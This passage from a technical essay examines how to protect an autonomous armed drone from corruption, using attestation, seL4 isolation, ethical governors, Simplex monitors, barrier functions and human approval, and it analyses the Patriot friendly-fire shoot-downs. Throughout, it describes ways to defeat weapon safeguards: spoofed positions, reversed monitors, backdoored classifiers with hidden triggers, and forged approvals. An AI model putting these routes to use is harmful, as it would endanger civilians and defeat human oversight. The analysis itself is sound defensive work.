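where H is a function that turns any data into a short number, such that finding different data with the same result is practically impossible. The depot sends the drone a random number, and the chip signs this number together with the final fingerprint. The random number prevents replay. If the fingerprint is not on the depot's list of approved versions, the depot refuses to issue that day's permission.

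In the fleet of 200 drones, attestation would detect a technician's change to the software on one drone, but not a corrupted update signed by the manufacturer, because all 200 would report the fingerprint the depot expected. It would also miss an intruder who took over a program after the chip had measured it. Attestation identifies the software, but the depot still has to decide whether to trust it.

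### Anti-tamper hardware

An enemy who captures a drone can open it and attack its chips directly. Anti-tamper hardware makes this slower and easier to detect. A protected chip may erase its keys if someone opens its casing or if its voltage or temperature leaves the normal range. Seals on the drone's body show maintenance crews whether someone has opened it.

A well-equipped laboratory can eventually defeat any of these protections, which is another reason to give each drone its own key. Even with separate keys, what the enemy learns about the design may help it attack the other drones.

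Tampering is more dangerous to civilians when the drone goes back into service. An enemy who secretly opens a drone in storage and replaces its firing circuit defeats every other protection, because that circuit makes the final check. The circuit should use its own key to answer the depot's attestation request, since a replacement would lack that key. This does not help if the enemy tampered with the circuit at the factory, before the army recorded its key.

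Sensitive anti-tamper hardware also disables drones that nobody has tampered with. If cold weather or a hard landing makes a chip erase its keys in 1 per cent of patrols, a drone that flies one patrol a day will lose its keys about once every 100 days. Crews may then resist the protection, much as the generals resisted locks on nuclear weapons.

### Hardware assumptions

A fair objection to the seL4 proofs is that they assume the processor works as specified. If a faulty chip lets one program write to another's memory, the isolation fails even though the kernel is correct. Klein and colleagues see some benefit in writing the assumptions down, because engineers then know what they have to test by other means.

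seL4's guarantee also depends on the processor. In 2018 the kernel ran on several processor families, but its full set of proofs, down to the machine code, covered only one. A manufacturer who switched to a cheaper chip could lose part of the guarantee without changing the kernel.

Putting the firing circuit on a separate chip makes the system less dependent on any one processor. An intruder who exploits a fault in the main processor might then move between the camera, navigation and planning programs, but would still lack a signed permission to fire. If both chips use the same faulty design, the fault could compromise both of them, which is called a common-cause failure.

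### Cost

The cost of this engineering is a better argument against protecting a small series of specialised drones than against protecting cheap, mass-produced ones. seL4 has been free to use since 2014, and most of the remaining cost is for design work that a manufacturer pays for once. If that work costs $5 million, it adds $25,000 to each drone in a fleet of 200. Spread over 250,000 drones, the number that the Russian volunteer group claimed to have converted, it adds $20 to each.

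Limited hardware does not rule out the approach either. The HACMS quadcopter's flight computer used eChronos, a verified operating system that runs on very simple processors. The designers also saved effort by confining the camera software instead of verifying it. Klein and colleagues claim that such methods can scale to real systems at low cost, but they developed the technology and had experts whom a small drone company may lack.

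Industry has been slow to adopt seL4. Collins Aerospace (2025) reported only an initial integration of seL4 with its software for autonomous missions, eight years after the helicopter's flight. Someone also has to check that the compartments and channels are still right in each new version of a drone, and an army that changes its software every few weeks in wartime will be tempted to skip the check.

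### False data through a permitted channel

Isolation does not stop an uncompromised component from passing on false data. If an adversary paints a pattern on a farm truck, the camera software may label the truck "armed vehicle" and send that label through a channel the access policy allows. Spoofed satellite signals reach the planning program in the same way, through an uncompromised navigation program.

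An attacker who steals an authorised user's identity poses a similar problem. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may give the aircraft any order, even one that destroys it, and they saw no straightforward defence against such an attacker. Their assumption is reasonable for a research helicopter, but an armed drone also needs limits on what authorised users can order, which a separate monitor can enforce.

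Isolation still makes false data less useful to an adversary. The painted truck produces a false label, but it gives the adversary no access to the drone's position or its signing checks, which each require a separate attack. If one breach exposed everything, aiming the drone at the market would not be much harder than disabling it. With isolation, one breach plausibly exposes only part of the system.

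## Prohibitions built into the machine

Isolation does not stop a strike based on a false label or on an unlawful order with a valid signature. To stop such a strike, the patrol drone's designers could add a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks each action and can block it before the drone carries it out. Engineers disagree about how much a monitor should encode about the law and about people. Some think that encoding too much makes a machine more dangerous once somebody corrupts it.

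### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known design is the ethical governor, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built for a simulated armed drone. Arkin's *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* starts from the hypothesis that robots can behave more ethically in battle than humans currently can.

The name comes from the device that kept a steam engine within safe speeds. The governor sits between the program that chooses actions and the parts that carry them out, and it works in four steps:

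1. It turns sensor data, maps and mission orders into statements such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital".
2. It checks a list of prohibitions. If any of them applies, the drone holds its fire.
3. It checks a list of obligations, such as an order to attack enemy convoys. If none applies, the drone also holds its fire.
4. It compares weapons and release points, discards those that break a prohibition, and looks for the combination that does the least collateral damage. If even that damage is too high for the target's assigned importance, the drone holds its fire.

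Steps 2 and 3 amount to one logical condition,

¬F₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Fₘ ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ),

where each F means that a prohibition applies, each O means that an obligation applies, ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or".

In one simulated test, the drone detected enemy soldiers at a funeral inside the permitted zone. The planning program proposed an attack, but the governor blocked it because the cemetery counted as cultural property. In another test, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings, though the bomb might still kill the people in the taxi. It allowed the strike because the convoy's assigned importance permitted limited collateral damage.

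These tests show that software can apply such rules consistently to the facts it receives. The simulation supplied those facts and used invented figures for the weapons' effects. Arkin's team openly assumed that accurate target recognition would become possible. If an adversary falsifies the drone's position or disguises a farm truck, the governor will correctly apply its rules to false information.

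An adversary also has reason to attack the governor's rules. Each rule has a marker that turns it on or off, so that operators can adapt the list to a mission. The design therefore requires two keys to change the rules from the law of war. An adversary who got past that check could switch off the rule on hospitals and leave everything else working normally.

### The MinAI proposal

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, think the governor attempts too much. They call it "MaxAI" and argue that its complicated reasoning could introduce fatal errors, especially when interests conflict. Their alternative, "MinAI", is a small, hard-coded suppressor that aborts a human-ordered strike if the weapon detects a protected symbol, a protected site or a sign of surrender. It never chooses a target or weighs civilian deaths against military advantage.

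MinAI would help against some kinds of corruption. If spoofing sent a missile towards a hospital, MinAI could use a camera to detect the red cross on the roof and stop the attack without relying on the missile's position. MinAI is also easier to verify than the governor because it is smaller.

However, a suppressor that looks for emblems, listed sites and surrender protects few civilians, because shoppers, farmers and markets carry no emblem. Galliott and Scholz mention a guided bomb that struck a railway bridge as a passenger train was crossing. Such a suppressor might not have recognised the train as a reason to stop. The governor is stricter in this respect, because it requires a positive reason to attack as well as the absence of a prohibition.

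MinAI also responds only to protected objects that the people who planned the strike did not expect. This exception lets commanders attack an enemy post after they have established that its red cross is false, but it makes the suppressor depend on the targeting data. If a technician secretly adds the town's ambulances to the drone's target list, and the drone treats everything on that list as expected, the red crosses on the ambulances will not stop it. Each exception should therefore require its own signatures, name a single object and expire quickly.

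Galliott and Scholz answer the objection that adversaries can fool image recognition with two experiments on altered stop signs. The signs fooled a classifier every time, but a detector that first had to find the sign in the scene recognised all of them. The later road tests on commercial cars only partly support this reply. Attempts to hide real signs, which are more like hiding a red cross, seldom worked, but false signs often deceived the cars.

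### False and missing emblems

An enemy can exploit MinAI by painting a red cross on an armed pickup to stop the patrol drone from firing. Additional Protocol I bans such misuse. According to the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), the ban applies even if no one intends the deception or falls for it. Perfidy is the separate crime of killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by feigning protected status. Some lawyers argue that it covers only the deception of humans, so it might not cover tricking a drone's software.

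Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2024), in *A next-generation protective emblem*, want emblems that machines can read by radar, radio or heat as well as by camera. They show two British armoured vehicles of the same type, one for engineers and one for medics, whose only visible difference is their small painted emblems. Under their proposal for hospitals, a weapon that received a hospital's radar signal would look up the site in a database, exchange signals with a radio tag there and then break off its attack.

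Hinck and colleagues acknowledge that an emblem that can stop an attack is more tempting to misuse than a painted one. Asking a human to decide doesn't remove the advantage of misuse, because the enemy may shoot the weapon down while it waits. They propose digital certificates issued by a central body such as the ICRC, which could cancel the certificates of anyone who misused them. Storage is a practical obstacle, since a standard certificate takes up one or two kilobytes and a passive radio tag holds about one. The ICRC is developing an authenticated emblem for computer networks, which was tested at an exercise run by a NATO cyber-defence centre.

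A certificate shows who issued an emblem, but a thief could move a genuine tag from an ambulance to an ammunition truck. The database would expose a tag stolen from a hospital because a hospital has a fixed address, but an ambulance has no fixed address to check.

A missing emblem is worse for civilians than a false one. Hinck and colleagues note that an adversary could make a hospital unrecognisable by jamming its signal. A weapon must therefore never treat the absence of a signal as permission to attack. They also suggest putting a radio tag on every weapon and sparing anyone without one. Jamming would then prevent attacks, which is a safer failure, but fighters would have a strong reason to remove their tags, and an adversary could hide one in a civilian's car.

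An emblem does not protect a site if the information never reaches the weapon. Hinck and colleagues cite a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, that US airstrikes destroyed in 2015, killing 42 people, even though its coordinates had been shared.

### Distinction as a rule

The rule "do not attack civilians" is easy to write in logical notation, but applying it requires determining whether a particular person is a civilian, which is hard. Hinck and colleagues show drone images in which some soldiers lie wounded and others lie in ambush. A rule that spares anyone lying still would protect both groups, and fighters would soon learn to lie still to avoid attack.

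Hinck and colleagues concede that many protections depend on context and are hard to formalise. They therefore propose training a model on a large set of images, which brings back the risk of poisoned training data.

Rules work better when they describe objects. The SMArt 155, an artillery shell that finds its own target without human confirmation, checks an object's shape, material and temperature, and attacks if two of the three match. A farm truck with a running engine is also warm and made of metal, so its safety would depend on how narrowly the makers set the limits. The ICRC notes that autonomous weapons now in use, such as anti-missile systems on warships, generally work in controlled environments against clearly defined military objects, and it is especially worried about weapons that target people. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* objects that critics treat reliability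 as a simple measure. The objection is fair, since a weapon that is very good at recognising incoming missiles may still be very poor at recognising farmers.

Proportionality is harder still, because military importance and collateral damage have no common unit. Arkin's prototype used a table with five levels of military importance and four of collateral damage, and the entries were invented for the demonstration. For a real drone, somebody would have to decide each entry. An adversary who changed one could raise the number of civilians the drone was allowed to kill, and the change would cause no visible fault.

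### The experiment with two robots

Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, helped develop robots that predict the consequences of their actions and choose the action that is best for people. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) later showed how easily such a robot can turn against the person it protects.

The experiment used two Nao robots, humanoids 60 centimetres tall, in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. A red robot played a human and a blue one played her assistant. The floor had two buttons, one on the left and one on the right. The correct button brought a reward and the other brought a penalty. Only the assistant knew which was correct.

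About once a second, the assistant considered five actions: do nothing, go to the left button, go to the right button, point to the left button, or point to the right button. It predicted where each action would leave both robots. It assumed that the human was heading for the button closest to her direction of travel, and that she would go to a button if the assistant pointed to it. If their paths would bring the robots within half a metre of each other, it predicted that both would stop.

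It then scored each predicted outcome with the formula

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(d − 0.25))),

where d is the final distance in metres from the wrong button. A robot standing on the wrong button scores 0.08, and one standing a metre away scores almost 1. The software calculated q_h for the human and q_e for the assistant, combined them into a total q, and carried out the action with the highest total if the best and worst differed by more than 0.2.

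Vanderelst and Winfield changed only the line that computed the total.

| Version | Total score | When the human heads for the correct button | When she heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | q = q_h | The assistant does nothing, and she reaches it | It points to the correct button, and she changes course |
| Competitive | q = q_e | It goes there itself and blocks her way | It goes to the correct button and ignores her |
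| Aggressive | q = −q_h | It points to the wrong button, and she changes course | It does nothing, and she reaches the wrong button |

In the aggressive version, an outcome with the human on the wrong button scores −0.08 and one with her safely away from it scores almost −1, so the assistant prefers the first. The predictions are the same as in the ethical version.

### The argument against ethical robots

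Vanderelst and Winfield draw a far-reaching conclusion from this small experiment. Their argument has five premises:

1. To protect a person, a robot must predict how its actions will affect that person and know which outcomes the person wants to avoid.
2. The same predictions and knowledge reveal which actions would harm the person most.
3. The difference between a protective robot and a harmful one can therefore be as small as the rule that ranks the outcomes.
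4. A dishonest manufacturer, a careless user or a hacker may change that rule.
5. A robot with explicit ethical rules is easier to turn into a weapon than one without them, because a few rules control so much of its behaviour.

They conclude that there are serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars, even with strong governance.

The first two premises are hard to deny, but they apply to much more than ethics. A driverless car has to predict where pedestrians will walk just to avoid hitting them, and it would keep this ability if its ethical rules were removed. The fourth premise depends on how well the designers protect the rules. Vanderelst and Winfield doubt that encryption would stop a determined attacker, who might steal the keys. But a thief with the right keys could also give the patrol drone direct orders.

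The conclusion depends most on the fifth premise, which the experiment did not test because it had no robot without an ethical layer for comparison. An adversary who controls the patrol drone's planning program can rewrite the drone's goals whether or not the program contains ethical rules.

Vanderelst and Winfield changed their minds about ethical robots without new evidence. An earlier version of their paper (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) described the same three experiments and still advocated ethical robots. In Robohub's *The dark side of ethical robots* (2016), Winfield wrote that the benefits far outweighed the risks. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), he was no longer sure.

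If a robot cannot confirm with a secure server that its rules are genuine, the 2016 version of the paper has it shut down, while the 2018 version has it carry on without its ethical rules. The later design may suit a household robot, but it would let an adversary remove an armed drone's prohibitions by cutting its connection to the server. A drone that cannot confirm its rules should lock its weapons.

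### A monitor that can only block

Reversing the score in the experiment was so effective because the ethical layer chose what the robot did. A monitor that can only block gives an adversary less to work with. If the planning program proposes an action a, the result is

a, if the monitor permits it; otherwise, hold fire.

This remains true however badly someone corrupts the monitor. Suppose an adversary reverses it, so that it permits prohibited strikes and blocks lawful ones. If one in 1,000 of the planning program's proposals is a prohibited strike made by mistake, the monitor now permits that one and blocks the other 999. The drone no longer defends the depot, and its rare mistakes have become dangerous. But the monitor cannot send the drone to the market, so an adversary who wants to do that must also corrupt the planning program.

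The reply to Vanderelst and Winfield therefore holds only if a refusal ends the engagement. If the planning program keeps proposing alternatives, a reversed monitor can reject lawful actions until a prohibited one comes up, so it is in effect selecting the action again. With the same error rate of 0.1 per cent and 1,000 independent proposals, the chance that at least one prohibited strike gets through is 63 per cent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

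Arkin's governor fails this test. It can request a new plan after a refusal, and it selects the weapon and release point itself by comparing expected harm. Reversing that comparison would have the same effect as reversing q in the experiment. MinAI comes closer to a pure block, if the weapon does not search for another target after it aborts.

The monitor must also be unable to block an order to stop, or a corrupted monitor could keep a missile on course. It needs its own isolated compartment, since an intruder who could reach both programs would not need to reverse anything.

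### The Simplex architecture

Holding fire is a safe default for a missile on its rack, but an aircraft in flight has no such default. The Simplex architecture, which Crenshaw (2008) traces to computer scientist Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", provides an alternative. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant for testing new control programs safely and updating them while the system was running.

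A Simplex system has three parts. A high-performance controller normally runs the machine. It may be complex and adaptive, and *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that it does not have to provide any guarantees. A simpler, verified controller can keep the machine safe but may do little else. A decision module monitors the machine's state and hands control to the simple controller before the high-performance one can cause a safety violation. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority.

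On the patrol drone, the simple controller might only turn back, circle the depot and keep the weapons locked. The decision module has to switch to this controller early enough that the drone doesn't cross the zone's boundary. If the drone flies straight at the boundary at 30 metres per second, needs a second to react and turns with a radius of 100 metres, it gets 130 metres closer before it is flying parallel to the boundary. If its position error has a standard deviation of 5 metres, a margin of three standard deviations adds 15 metres, so the module should switch at least 145 metres from the boundary.

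The approach greatly reduces the amount of software that must be correct. The drone will still turn back even if the learned planning program contains errors or a backdoor. But Mehmood (2021) notes that the decision module and the simple controller belong to the trusted core, so corrupting either can defeat the protection. Mehmood also describes a variant that guarantees safety even if nobody has verified the simple controller.

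Most Simplex research aims to stop machines from crashing. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that monitors for cars have mainly checked for collisions, road edges and feasible manoeuvres, and adds checks on restricted regions and on whether the car can still complete its journey. Weapons need these wider checks even more, because a drone can fly without crashing and still bomb a market.

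### Barrier functions

A control barrier function replaces the sudden switch with a continuous limit. Designers choose a function h(x) of the machine's state x that is positive where the machine is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The controller may issue only commands u that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh(x),

where α is a positive constant. The condition allows h to fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero. A machine that starts with a positive h keeps h at or above h(0)e^(−αt), so it never reaches the boundary.

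For many machines, the state changes as dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, and the condition becomes

∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + αh(x) ≥ 0,

where ∇h is the direction in which h rises fastest. This is a linear inequality in the command, the form that *Barrier Certificate based Safe Control for LiDAR-based Systems* (2022) describes. The software can therefore quickly find the permitted command closest to the one that the planning program wanted.

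If h is the distance to the boundary and α is 0.1 per second, the drone may approach at up to 30 metres per second when it is 300 metres away, 10 metres per second at 100 metres and 1 metre per second at 10 metres. A fixed-wing drone can't fly that slowly, so it has to turn until it is flying almost parallel to the boundary.

A barrier filter changes commands rather than only blocking them, so an adversary can reverse its effect. If someone reversed the sign of the barrier function h, the filter would push the drone towards the boundary and, once it was outside, keep it there. Designers can reasonably use barrier functions for flight and a monitor that can only block commands for the missiles.

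### Limits of area and time

All of these methods can enforce a geographic limit, but they require the drone's position. Suppose the marked zone is a circle around the depot with a radius of 500 metres, so that h is 500 minus the drone's distance from the depot in metres. The market is 3,000 metres from the depot. A false signal that shifts the computed position by that distance causes two failures.

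| True position | Computed position | True h | Computed h | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | Depot | 500 | 500 | Permits, correctly |
| Market | Market | −2,500 | −2,500 | Blocks, correctly |
| Market | Depot | −2,500 | 500 | Permits a strike on the market |
| Depot | Market | 500 | −2,500 | Blocks a lawful defence |

In the third row, the monitor is uncompromised and its mathematics is correct, but the proof that h stays positive applies only to the computed position. It therefore doesn't protect the shoppers, who are at the true position.

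A margin helps against small position errors, but no practical margin covers an error of three kilometres. If the position may be wrong by up to 100 metres, designers can shrink the radius of the permitted circle from 500 metres to 400, which removes 36 per cent of its area.

Researchers have tried to extend the guarantees to machines that receive false sensor data. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) gives conditions that guarantee safety for a simple class of systems, and *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) proposes a filter for robots under severe spoofing. Any such guarantee has to assume some limit on what the adversary can falsify, because no calculation can reveal that a drone is over the market if every sensor gives the readings it would give over the depot.

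A time limit needs a clock but not the drone's position. Satellite signals also carry the time, so if a drone sets its clock by them, one false signal could disable both its time limit and its position limit. A cheap onboard timer that satellite signals can't reset is accurate enough for the time limit.

Combined with a maximum speed, the timer also limits how far the drone can fly while armed. Suppose the depot's guards let the drone arm only while they can see it overhead, and it disarms after 90 seconds. At 20 metres per second with a tailwind of 10, it can travel 2.7 kilometres in that time, so it disarms before it reaches the market, even if its software miscalculates its position. The designers must still allow for the missile's range.

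### Safeguards that fail together

Two safeguards that an attack defeats with a probability of 0.01 each should fail together with a probability of 0.0001 (0.01 × 0.01), or once in 10,000 attacks. This holds only if they fail independently. If a share β of the defeats has a cause that defeats both, the probability is

βp + ((1 − β)p)²,

where p is the probability of defeating one safeguard. When a tenth of defeats share a cause, the result is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.001. The pair is then almost 11 times as likely to fail as the simple multiplication suggests.

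| Share of defeats with a common cause | Failures of two safeguards per million attacks | Failures of three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 |
| 1% | 198 | 101 |
| 10% | 1,081 | 1,001 |
| 50% | 5,025 | 5,000 |
| All | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The last column assumes that a shared cause defeats all three safeguards. With a share of 10 per cent, the third safeguard prevents only 80 of the 1,081 failures. Designers would do better to look for what the first two have in common than to add a third.

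A geographic limit and a stored list of hospital coordinates both depend on the system's computed position, so one false signal can defeat both safeguards. A camera that detects a red cross depends on images instead. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that simple redundancy remains vulnerable to faults shared by learned components, and that using different algorithms or types of sensor reduces this overlap. *GURU* (2026) cites experience from nuclear plants, where the main concern is software faults common to every identical copy and the established defence is to use different designs.

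Using different designs is not always an improvement, because each design gets a smaller share of the budget. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's paper, summarises Sha's finding that dividing resources this way can raise or lower reliability, and that a simple, reliable core matters more. For example, one well-funded monitor might fail in 1 per cent of attacks, and two cheaper ones in 5 per cent each. If a tenth of the cheaper monitors' failures share a cause, both fail in 0.7 per cent of attacks, and the pair is the better choice. If a fifth do, both fail in 1.2 per cent, and the single monitor is better.

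### Wrongful blocking

Every safeguard that can block a strike will sometimes block a lawful one. If three safeguards each independently block 5 per cent of lawful strikes, together they block 14 per cent (1 − 0.95³). For the depot's guards, this means the drone does nothing in about one attack in seven. An enemy can raise that figure by painting emblems on trucks or sending false position signals.

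Safety proofs can make this worse. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that fast checks based on precomputed conditions become overcautious when those conditions are restrictive. The decision module then takes control from a planning program that was operating safely.

In the traditional Simplex design, the simple controller stays in charge permanently once it has taken over, so an enemy could end a patrol by causing one false alarm at the start. Phan, Grosu and colleagues found little research on how to hand control back (*Neural Simplex Architecture*, 2019). If control returns automatically, the enemy has to keep causing alarms, but a drone still under attack may get its weapons back too early. The patrol drone could resume normal flight by itself and keep its missiles locked until the officers sign a new permission.

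Crews who see the drone refuse lawful strikes will ask for an override. Hinck and colleagues expect that a human could overrule an emblem that turns out to be false, but warn that an army could also program its weapons to ignore genuine ones. An adversary who obtained a general override would no longer need to deceive the monitor. An override should therefore cover one target for a short time and leave the other prohibitions in force.

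How much wrongful blocking is acceptable depends on what the weapon protects. The depot's guards can do without the drone, but if a system shoots down missiles aimed at a town, civilians may die each time its monitor wrongly blocks a launch. Its designers therefore cannot treat holding fire as the safe choice, and have to compare the danger from falling debris with the danger of letting the missile through.

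## Human approval and recall

A monitor blocks only the strikes that somebody has written a rule against. A person watching the patrol drone's video feed might stop a strike for a reason no rule covers, such as wedding ribbons on the truck. Whether they can depends on what they see, how much time they have and whether the drone still receives their orders.

### Approving, supervising and setting limits

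Scharre describes three forms of human control. A person "in the loop" approves each attack, as in the drone's approval mode. A person "on the loop" watches and can halt an attack, as in supervised mode. A person "out of the loop" sets limits before launch, such as the area, time and type of target, and cannot intervene afterwards. Course slides on MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) call the first two management by consent and management by exception.

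Each form gives a person a different chance of noticing corruption.

| Corruption | Approving each attack | Supervising | Setting limits beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pattern or a hidden trigger gives a farm truck the label "armed vehicle" | Noticeable if the picture is true and clear | The same, if the person looks in time | Not noticeable |
| Spoofing places the market inside the marked zone | Noticeable if the picture shows stalls where the map shows a depot | The same, with less time to compare | Not noticeable |
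| A technician adds ambulances to the target list | Noticeable when the drone first proposes one | The same, if the person looks in time | Noticeable only if someone rereads the list before launch |
| An intruder falsifies the picture | Noticeable only from another source | Noticeable only from another source | Not noticeable |
| A forged message grants approval | Noticeable only once the missile has gone | Does not arise, since the drone needs no approval | Does not arise |

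Despite the poor result in the last column, limits have an advantage over the other forms because they hold even if nobody notices the corruption, as long as the same breach cannot also change them. But the person has to predict how the drone will behave inside the limits, and a corrupted drone does not behave as predicted. An army can combine the forms, for example by limiting the area and the number of missiles and also requiring approval for each missile.

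### When a person is a real safeguard

A person can protect civilians from a corrupted weapon only if they have information that does not depend on the corrupted part, enough time to act on it and a working way to stop the attack. If each of these is present in 90 per cent of attacks, independently of the others, the person can stop about 73 per cent of attacks (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

Suppose an intruder alters a drone's camera software so that it shows an armed pickup in place of a bus. The operator has five minutes and a reliable radio. They study the picture carefully and approve the strike, because looking longer at a false picture only confirms what it shows. Phoning a guard who can see the road would help far more than another five minutes.

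A careful person can also be wrong when several sources agree. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to approaching enemy fighters, so he authorised his men to fire. Nobody had falsified any information, but his men hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos wants humans to keep the decision to kill, but he accepts that software that flagged contradictions between sources might have changed the outcome.

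Now suppose the picture is accurate and shows shoppers in the back of a farm truck, but the drone is in supervised mode and fires four seconds after it announces a strike. The operator needs two seconds to find the truck on the screen, three to recognise the passengers as shoppers and one to press the button, so the order to stop comes two seconds after launch. If the missile flies for eight seconds, the operator has six left to steer it away, provided it accepts corrections and there is an empty place to send it.

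Designers could make the drone wait 20 seconds, but this helps less if the operator is also watching other drones. An operator who supervises ten drones, each announcing one strike a minute, has an average of six seconds per strike. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

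### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. These are the best-documented failures of human control over a highly automated weapon, and neither involved an attacker.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the Patriot missile system's two modes. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot, on and off, for more than 35 years. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. The Army's first guidance was not to use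 the automatic mode. The Army changed this guidance after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used the mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which come too fast for a person to control each step.

The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors, of which these bear most on the crew's decision:

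- The Patriot's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. Its criteria covered many such missiles from around the world and were too broad for the threat from Iraq.
- The aircraft did not answer the battery's identification signal. Its transponder had a fault, probably a power failure, which the cockpit instruments may not have shown.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
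- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and no wider picture of the airspace.
- The crew had about one minute to decide, and their training had taught them to fire early and to trust the system.

The crew followed their rules of engagement. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

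The inquiry calls the battery's operation "autonomous", meaning that the battery was cut off from its headquarters' data. The MIT slides suggest that both shoot-downs happened in automatic mode. Scharre writes that the Tornado engagement needed human approval, and the inquiry's account of a crew deciding whether to fire supports him.

After this incident, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before any shot. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready". According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare. But the batteries below him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

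Hawley attributes the false track to radar interference. A press report in the AI Incident Database gives US Central Command's version, in which the battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile. In both accounts, the people in command saw a track for a missile that did not exist.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide and could have declined to fire, but they had almost no information from outside their own battery. MIT Technology Review notes that radar planes were tracking friendly aircraft and could in theory have told the batteries to hold fire, but the batteries had little or no contact with them. In the second case, the officer did not realise that his order would start an attack, so he had no reason to stop one. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thinks the board was unfair and judged with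 hindsight.

In March 2026, in another case of friendly fire, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15s without killing anyone. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported days later that neither government had explained how it happened. Some accounts blamed a Patriot missile system and others a Kuwaiti fighter jet, so the incident is not yet evidence about automation.

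### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough. An Army investigation quoted by Scharre criticised the Patriot units for "trusting the system without question".

Such trust is understandable, because the system was nearly always right. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the 30 days of the campaign and nine engagements of ballistic missiles, at least eight of them successful. The Patriot mistakenly fired on only about one flight in 20,500, but 2 of its 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, were mistaken. A crew that judged the system by all the aircraft it had left alone would trust it far more than one that judged it by its decisions to fire.

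Boredom makes human supervision less reliable. Major General Michael Vane, who wanted to know how to keep crews vigilant, described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks humans are very poor at supervising a nearly autonomous system, because they have to stay alert for long periods and track a wide situation in which almost nothing happens. In his view, an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is fully automatic in practice. He described the problem in a 1992 paper, and the Army then reduced the experience and training of its crews.

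Two shoot-downs show that trained people can let a wrong attack through, but not how often they do. Suppose the patrol drone's operator rejects 90 per cent of wrong requests when looking carefully. After months of correct requests, the operator looks carefully at only one in five and approves the rest at a glance. The operator now rejects only 18 per cent of wrong requests (0.2 × 0.9), although the procedure still requires a human to approve every strike.

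An adversary benefits when operators stop checking a system that has been reliable, and can do so without doing anything to the operators. A classifier with a backdoor may label every truck correctly for a year, which gives its operators good reason to stop checking its labels before the trigger appears.

An army can measure how often operators approve requests they should refuse by mixing false requests with real ones while the missiles are locked, much as airports insert images of weapons into luggage scans. If an operator approves 4 of 20 false requests, the estimated rate is 20 per cent, but with so few requests the true rate could be from about 6 to 44 per cent. Such tests also give operators a reason to keep checking requests, unless they learn to tell the false ones from the real ones.

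The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over the Patriot. Hawley reports that the Army changed the chain of command for engagements and began teaching crews to question the system's labels, but did not lengthen training by much. The Air Force went further and took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. The batteries launched nothing more in that campaign, so they made no more mistakes of this kind. No more ballistic missiles came either, but Hawley notes that they often leave too little time to ask for permission.

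More human control therefore suits the patrol drone better than it suits a missile-defence battery, unless the battery's crew also gets better information.

### Stop orders that do not arrive

Recall means ordering a weapon to stop its attack and come back. The order needs the same signature check as any other command, since an enemy who could forge it could recall the depot's drones just before an attack. Jamming the radio link can still block a signed order.

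Designers can make the drone need regular permission to stay armed, rather than rely on a stop order. The depot sends a signed renewal every ten seconds, and the firing circuit locks the missiles when several renewals in a row fail to arrive. Jamming then disarms the drone, whereas it could block a stop order and leave the drone armed.

The number of missed renewals to allow is a compromise. Suppose that one renewal in ten is lost by chance, independently of the others.

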